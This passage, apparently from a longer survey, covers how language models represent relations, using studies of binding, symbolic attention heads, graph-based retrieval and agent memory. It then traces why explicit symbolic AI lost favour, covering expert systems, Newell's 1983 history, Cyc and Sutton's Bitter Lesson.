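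Swapping the positions of the tagged vectors in the text hardly changed the answers, so the tags do not simply record a word's position. They seem to record the order in which the text introduced the pairs. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) locates this order in a particular part of the vectors and reports that altering it affects which attribute the model retrieves.

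Order works well for two or three pairs but poorly for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared it with two other possible methods, using pairs of texts like these:

- **First text.** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Second text.** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

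They ran the model on the second text, took the vector from the end of the question, and inserted it at the same point while the model processed the first text. The answer then depends on what the vector carries:

| Information in the inserted vector | Answer for the first text |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair, here the second | Jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself, pie | Pie |

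With 20 groups of entities, position controlled the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two methods mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A simple model that combined all three methods predicted the language models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. The tags found in the earlier experiment therefore explain only part of how models bind entities in longer texts.

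### Attention heads that use variables

A production system needs more than pairings, because its rules contain variables that can stand for anything. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something like these variables in Llama3-70B. They gave the model two examples of a pattern made of random words, such as "lamp river lamp" and "stone cloud stone", and then the beginning of a third, "fork green". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "fork". If the examples had followed ABB, like "lamp river river", the answer would be "green". The model answered 95% of these problems correctly.

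The researchers identified three groups of attention heads that divide up the work:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, connect the third word of each example with the earlier word it repeats. Their output mostly records whether that was the first or the second word, in other words A or B, and much less which word it was.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, use the earlier examples to predict that the next item will be an A.
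3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that currently stands for A, which is "fork".

Newell's interpreter bound variables to letters in much the same way.

To check that the first two groups of heads handle variables, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which every example ended in the same word, but that word filled variable A in one prompt and variable B in the other. Copying the heads' outputs from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the other rule's answer. Switching off the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all of them were off.

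The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still contain traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The experiments cover only two patterns, and both depend on a single relation, sameness.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns to find out what produces such variables. They swapped the average vector for A with the one for B inside each network, and measured how often this changed the answer to the one the other rule would give. They call this the flip rate. It depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

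| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Words that only ever fill one role | Near 0% if all do | 98% if none do |

The design of the network mattered much less. Removing features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols left the flip rate at 90% or more. A plain network without attention reached 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps. The same plain design also learned binding tags. At least when the training data are varied enough, these results count against the idea behind PrediNet that a network needs a relational structure from the start.

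But networks with the same flip rate may use different mechanisms. Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups of heads. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the vectors until the right word was in the part that determines the output. It is unknown how the plain network applies the rule. The test also has only two rules, so it changes a single binary choice, which is much simpler than a rule with several conditions.

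### When a relation contradicts the training data

Random words test whether a network can apply a relation to new things. A harder test is whether it still follows the relation when the training data suggest a different answer. *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models* (Puebla, Martin and Doumas, 2019) applies this harder test to Story Gestalt, a connectionist model of story comprehension from 1992, and to a sequence-to-sequence network with attention, a design Google had used for translation.

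The networks learned from at least 500,000 stories that the researchers generated from five scripts. In a restaurant story, two people decide to go out, the text states whether the restaurant is expensive and how far away it is, and someone orders, pays and tips. The networks then had to reproduce the sentence about the distance, for example, or about the tip. Every answer was in the story, and both did well on stories like those in training. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

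| Change to the story | Story Gestalt | Sequence-to-sequence network |
|---|---|---|
| A person who had never been in a restaurant story | Failed, naming familiar guests instead | Passed |
| A nearby expensive restaurant, when all earlier ones had been far away | Poor | Worse |
| The usual sentences in random order | Declined | Declined further |

A person who reads that a restaurant is near does not then say that it is far away. Puebla and colleagues concluded that neither network can bind independent roles and fillers as it processes text.

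The training data could also explain the failure. Price predicted distance perfectly in every story, so a network could answer correctly without using the distance. Li and Webb produced a similar failure on purpose. They trained networks on words that each filled only one role, then tested them with the roles reversed. The networks failed with a vocabulary of 100 words but passed with a much larger one, although the training data tied words to roles just as strictly. The tasks differ too much for this result to be conclusive, but it suggests that such failures need not come from a permanent limit on what the networks can represent.

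Large language models use relations more flexibly in working memory than in long-term memory. Llama3-70B scored 95% on random words, which shows that it can apply a simple relation in working memory to words it has probably never seen together. For long-term memory, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They found the same one-way learning when they trained other models on invented facts. Models could, however, reverse a fact given in the prompt. Hinton's 1986 family-tree network also learned relations in only one direction.

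### Are these relations explicit?

The linear maps are not evidence of explicit relations, which would need separate symbols that the model itself can read, match and recombine. Researchers calculate the matrix for "plays the instrument" from the model's behaviour, and the experiments don't show that the model stores the matrix or looks it up. The model represents Miles Davis as a vector that mixes information about the trumpet with much other information.

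Binding tags come closer to explicit relations. The model matches them with each other, and researchers can move them from one entity to another. But in Quillian's terms a tag is an unlabelled association, because it shows only that the doctor and the bank belong together, not that the doctor is in the bank.

*Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks* (Evans and Collins, 2013) had already described what a neural system would need to add the relation's label. Connections between neurons carry no labels, so the relation needs its own nodes. To represent that a particular flower is in a particular garden, the scheme uses one node for this fact and links it to a shared node for "is within". A binding tag does part of the job of the fact's node, but the binding experiments do not identify anything that does the job of the shared relation node.

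The variables in Llama3-70B come closest to explicit relations, because the model forms them, uses them to make predictions and replaces them with new words. However, they are approximate, and the evidence covers only one relation. It is reasonable to conclude that language models build partly explicit relations in working memory as they read, while their long-term knowledge of facts is mostly implicit.

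These experiments provide the kind of evidence from inside the system that Anderson thought psychologists lacked in 1978. Researchers can change any unit in a language model and observe the effect. They still have to choose how to describe what they find, and a description that predicts a model's answers well may divide the network into parts that don't match its actual structure.

### Keeping relations outside the network

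Developers who want relations that people can read and correct can store them outside the model. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way to give a language model an external memory, cuts documents into passages, represents each as a vector, and adds the passages closest to the question to the model's prompt. It does not need relations. GraphRAG, a system from Microsoft, first extracts entities and relations from the documents and builds a graph from them. The extraction automates the work that Quillian's coders did by hand.

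An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over time, and its memory also has to change as it works. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) distinguishes three stages: building a graph from existing information, retrieving the relevant part, and updating the graph after each observation or action. Quillian's TLC never reached the updating stage.

Some of these systems use a graph search that closely resembles spreading activation. HippoRAG2 starts from the entities most similar to the question and uses Personalised PageRank, in which each node repeatedly divides its score among its links. Suppose a question mentions the lawyer and the park, and each starts with a score of ½. If the graph holds three facts about the lawyer and one about the park, the fact that the lawyer is in the park receives ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1 = 0.67 in the first step. The other two facts about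 the lawyer receive 0.17 each. Anderson's explanation of the fan effect divides activation in the same way.

Other agent designs refer to the older models directly. The simulated townspeople that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023 retrieve memories by how recent, important and relevant they are. Recency and relevance work much like past use and current context in ACT-R's activation equation, but the memories are plain sentences without links. *Nested Episodic State Topology (NEST)* (Ishant, 2026) instead puts everything into labelled graphs. NEST has a large graph for lasting beliefs, a small one for working memory, and six classes of link, including causal, spatial and temporal ones. Ishant shows how to express ACT-R, Soar and semantic networks in this notation, but presents NEST as a foundation for later work rather than a tested model.

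Whether a graph improves on plain text depends on the question. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) compared the two with the same preparation, retrieval and generation settings, and found that plain retrieval did better on questions about factual details, while graphs did better on questions that required more reasoning. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found the same pattern. On simple questions about novels, plain retrieval found 83.2% of the necessary evidence, while the graph tended to add related but redundant material. Graphs did better than plain retrieval on more complex questions because they could connect facts from distant parts of a text.

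The ranking also changes with the test. *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026) argues that plain vector retrieval is almost enough. Microsoft's GraphRAG came last on some of its datasets, but the pattern reversed on two others, COVID-QA and eManual. In *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems for long conversations by changing one component at a time, and found that implementation details that earlier papers often left out substantially affected the results. So when a complete graph system beats a complete text system, the links may not be the reason.

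## Why explicit relations lost favour

Developers still attach graphs to language models, but the models now do much of the work that AI researchers of the 1970s expected explicit relations to do. Researchers have offered at least seven reasons for the change, and each fits some of the early systems better than others:

| Explanation | A case that supports it | A case it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
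| People had to enter the knowledge by hand | Quillian's coders drew every link | Soar made new rules from its own problem solving |
| Links had no definite meaning | Woods's black telephone | KL-ONE's successors defined links in logic |
| Matching took too long | Some of Soar's learned rules | R1's cycles took about as long however many rules it had |
| Programs were brittle, failing in cases nobody had foreseen | R1 left a subtask unfinished if a rule was missing | Soar's version of R1 could search when it lacked a rule |
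| They fitted graded human judgements poorly | The 1969 hierarchy could not explain why robins are easier than chickens | Activation in ACT-R varies by degree |
| They did not learn | Quillian's 1966 model | ACT-R, Soar and FOIL |
| They did not resemble the brain | The hierarchy explains semantic dementia badly | Back-propagation succeeded, though the brain is not known to use it |

Researchers dealt with unclear links and graded judgements while still using symbols. These problems explain why researchers replaced the simple networks of the 1960s with better ones, but not why interest later moved to neural networks.

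Psychologists who wanted to explain how patients lose their knowledge cared that semantic networks and production systems were unlike the brain, but this can't have mattered much to engineers, who adopted back-propagation for its results.

A modern neural network needs far more computation than R1 did, but a trained image network does nearly the same calculations for every picture, so its developers know the amount in advance and can spread the work over many processors. The computation needed to match a rule is harder to predict, as Soar's developers found, so matching could still be a reason that production systems lost favour.

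Expert systems and neural networks can both be brittle. A medical expert system given a description of reddish spots on a rusty car may diagnose measles. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe a similar error by ChatGPT, which told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. The systems differ more in how developers correct such errors. Developers have to find and write the missing rule for an expert system, but they can train a neural network on more examples.

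Hand coding limited what these systems could learn. Soar and FOIL did learn, but only from material that someone had already put into symbols, such as a list of who is whose father. Hinton's 1986 family-tree network had the same limitation. Neural networks gained a clear advantage when they could learn from photographs, sound recordings and ordinary text without anyone translating them into symbols first. This required large collections of data and fast computers, which helps explain why the change came so long after back-propagation.

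### The division as Newell saw it in 1983

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dated about thirty disputes that had shaped the field. Newell warned readers that he was "a partisan in some of the history" and that many of the dates were rough. In the early 1960s, researchers of all persuasions still attended the same conferences. Five disputes then lined up and separated AI from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, and from research on pattern recognition:

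| AI | Cybernetics and pattern recognition |
|---|---|
| Symbols | Continuous quantities |
| Solving problems | Recognising things |
| Ideas from psychology | Ideas from the study of nerves |
| Programs that perform a task | Programs that learn |
| One step at a time | Many steps in parallel |

By about 1965 the split was complete, with AI researchers in computer science departments and their rivals in electrical engineering. In 1971 the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

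The early symbolic programs therefore lacked learning partly because researchers had chosen to work on something else. Newell also gave a technical reason, which was that anyone building a learning program had to invent both a set of possible programs and a way to search it for better ones. Production systems, which can grow one rule at a time, supplied the set, and Newell credited them with a revival of research on learning in the late 1970s. He also recognised that if production systems were the wrong way to organise a program, the many people who had chosen them would all be going in an unproductive direction.

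Newell expected neural networks to become a substantial subfield again, "this time within AI", but gave no sign that he expected them to take over. He also called it a myth that reasoning is fairly easy to automate and recognition very hard. That idea has held up better than he expected, since a program proved theorems in 1956, but programs could not reliably recognise everyday objects in photographs until the 2010s.

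### The expert-systems market and government programmes

Vayre (2022) separates AI as a science from AI as a business when tracing its early successes and failures, and in the 1980s the business grew and shrank much faster than the research changed. According to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Many companies then failed to deliver what they had promised, and customers found, as DEC had with XCON, that large rule sets were expensive to maintain.

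The makers of Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp quickly, got into trouble even earlier. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough for most customers. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and its larger rival Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

The fall of Lisp machines is weak evidence against production systems, which do not need special hardware. In 1985 NASA wrote CLIPS, a production-system language that uses Rete, in C so that its expert systems could run on conventional computers. Banks and insurers continued to use similar programs under the name "business rules". The industry had sold expert systems as a general route to machine intelligence, but after the crash companies used them as one programming technique among many.

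Governments had helped to raise expectations. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that would perform logical inference. It cost more than 50 billion yen and produced working machines, but there was no market for them. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and the United States with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the defence research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

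According to Newell, DARPA was already pressing AI researchers for practical results in the 1970s. In the late 1980s, it cut much of its funding for expert systems when they fell short of its goals. The same programmes that paid for symbolic work also funded Sphinx, a speech recogniser at Carnegie Mellon that learned probabilities from recordings, and so helped develop the competing approach.

### From the 1986 volumes to graphics processors

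In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that made back-propagation widely known among psychologists. The conference now called NeurIPS first met the following year. Critics responded quickly. In addition to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack, a long 1988 critique by Steven Pinker and Alan Prince examined a network from the volumes that had learned the past tense of English verbs. The network made mistakes on verbs it had not seen before, such as giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

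The volumes gave psychologists a serious alternative to rules and labelled links, but by the early 2000s many machine-learning researchers preferred other statistical methods, which were easier to analyse and often worked better on the small data sets of the time.

Opinion changed quickly after October 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton presented a network that had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. They trained it on two graphics processors, video game chips that can do many multiplications at once. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right category 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry.

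In an interview with the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, a researcher recalled that computer vision specialists struggled to accept the result. Someone asked Yann LeCun, who had built similar networks in the 1980s, whether the new ones were fundamentally different, and he reportedly answered that they were exactly the same. That slightly overstates the similarity, since the 2012 network also used some newer training techniques, but it supports the view that data and computing power made most of the difference.

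The ImageNet result is only indirect evidence against explicit relations. The methods that lost were statistical programs, not semantic networks, and they relied on hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures. ImageNet even took its categories from WordNet, a semantic network of English words built by hand at Princeton.

### Counting citations

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, tried to measure the rivalry between symbolic and connectionist AI from academic publications. In February 2018 they searched the Web of Science database and found 65,522 symbolic publications, using terms such as "expert system", "knowledge representation" and "Lisp", and 106,278 connectionist ones, using terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". They then compared how many publications from each group other researchers had cited over time, allowing for growth in the whole database.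 On this measure, the symbolic approach led from the early 1960s, and the connectionist approach clearly regained the lead in the mid-1990s, well before the ImageNet result.

The search terms limit what the comparison can show. They include neither "semantic network" nor "production system", so many papers on the models of Quillian, Newell and Anderson may be missing. "Minimax", one of the symbolic terms, is also common in statistics, so the symbolic count may include unrelated papers. Researchers who use an artificial neural network to forecast rainfall are counted as connectionists regardless of their views on the mind. The connectionist share can therefore rise as engineers find new uses for neural networks, even if nobody stops working on symbols.

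In a second analysis, Cardon and colleagues took 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and linked authors who are often cited together. An algorithm divided the 100 most cited authors into two clear groups, with Newell and Simon in one and Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton in the other. The symbolic group also contains Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two of the best-known critics of symbolic AI, so the groups show who appears in the same discussions, whether or not they agree. They still confirm that by 2018 the literature had divided along much the same line as in Newell's history.

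### Cyc, the long trial of hand-entered knowledge

Cyc's lack of success suggests that hand coding did not fail only because people gave up too soon. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American computer companies had formed in response to Japanese competition. In *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat recalled that AI programs kept having impressive early successes and then hitting "the very same brick wall". He thought the programs lacked common sense, and planned to enter enough of it by hand for Cyc to learn the rest by reading.

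Lenat (1995) gave examples of the facts Cyc needed: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Writers rarely state such facts because they assume their readers know them, so Lenat's staff looked for places where a text relied on unstated knowledge. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", for example, a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse because barns don't have heads. The staff recorded this kind of fact in logic, as generally as they could: animals have heads, and normally one each.

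General rules saved Lenat's staff a great deal of work on Cyc. They gave it the biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. From these, Cyc could infer that a moose is not a mouse. Storing a separate statement for every pair would have taken about 50 million statements for 10,000 kinds of living thing.

The project still became far larger than planned. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, it had tens of millions of hand-written assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, gives totals of about 30 million assertions and $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion. Hiring more people did not help much, because larger teams worked less coherently and got less done in total.

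Cyc also faced the trade-off between expressive power and speed. It began with a format like today's knowledge graphs, but its developers wanted to represent statements such as "Iran plans to..." or "Jane believes that...". By the late 1980s they had moved to a much more expressive logic, for which no fast general method of reasoning is known.

Lenat's team responded by adding specialised reasoners to Cyc, increasing their number from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 in 2023. One handles chains of location by working out in advance everything that follows from facts such as "Austin is in Texas", so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following each link. The team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. After they switched it off, Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. Cyc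 thus kept its expressive language but gave up any guarantee of finding every conclusion that follows from its facts.

The project did produce working applications. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described a system for the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors search in ordinary English for patients suitable for clinical studies. The system was meant to explain each choice step by step, an advantage of explicit relations that a language model can't easily match.

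Cyc's developers also took part in a rare outside test. Starting in 2002, three teams each encoded 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and tested their programs on questions from an exam for American secondary-school students. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* reports that all three systems produced results comparable to people's, but at a cost of $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages.

Cyc never became able to learn mainly by reading, which Lenat had originally expected to happen in the mid-1990s. Liu concludes that the project failed and that its secrecy made matters worse. Cyc is strong evidence that decades of hand coding do not by themselves produce general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about explicit relations in general, because it was one company's design, and outsiders could not examine most of it or find out which parts limited it.

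Large language models have since undermined one of the reasons for building Cyc by learning much of this common sense from text, even though writers seldom state it directly. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two approaches, with a language model suggesting knowledge for a system like Cyc and each checking the other's conclusions.

### Sutton's argument and its critics

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from cases of this kind in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that progress then levels off and general methods that use growing computer power overtake those programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends two general methods, search and learning.

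Search was also the central method of Newell and Simon's early programs, and chess programs that rely on it represent the board and its pieces explicitly. Newell noted in 1983 that the best chess programs of the mid-1970s examined about a million positions per move. Sutton's argument therefore counts more against entering knowledge by hand, as Cyc's staff did, than against representing things and relations as symbols.

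Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in reply that successful networks also depend on human ingenuity, which has moved into their design and training data. Image networks, for example, contain a structure called convolution that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and people had to label the pictures used to train them. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling added that built-in knowledge remains valuable when data are scarce.

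Both replies limit Sutton's claim without refuting it. Convolution is a very general assumption, much closer to what Sutton recommends than to 30 million separate facts. Given enough data, transformers later learned to recognise images well without it. Welling's point is stronger for a rare disease or a company's internal records, where there may be few examples to learn from. Sutton's examples also come from tasks where a program only needs to perform well on average, whereas a pharmacist's database needs each fact to be right.

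### Three fields, three dates

Psychologists began to give up the strict hierarchy in the early 1970s, after experiments by Conrad and by Rips and colleagues. Neural networks that learn became a major alternative to explicit relations after 1986, but they did not replace the older theories. Anderson published ACT-R in 1993, and psychologists still use it alongside neural networks.

Researchers in knowledge representation moved from informal networks to logic between about 1975 and 1985, and most continued to use logic. Explicit relations then spread much more widely through the Web standards of 2004 and the knowledge graph that Google announced in May 2012. Five months later, the ImageNet result led many other researchers to turn to neural networks.

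During the 1990s, statistical methods became more popular in machine learning than programs that learn symbolic rules, such as FOIL. Neural networks became the leading method only after 2012, first for speech and images, then for translation around 2016, and for most other language tasks after the transformer appeared in 2017.
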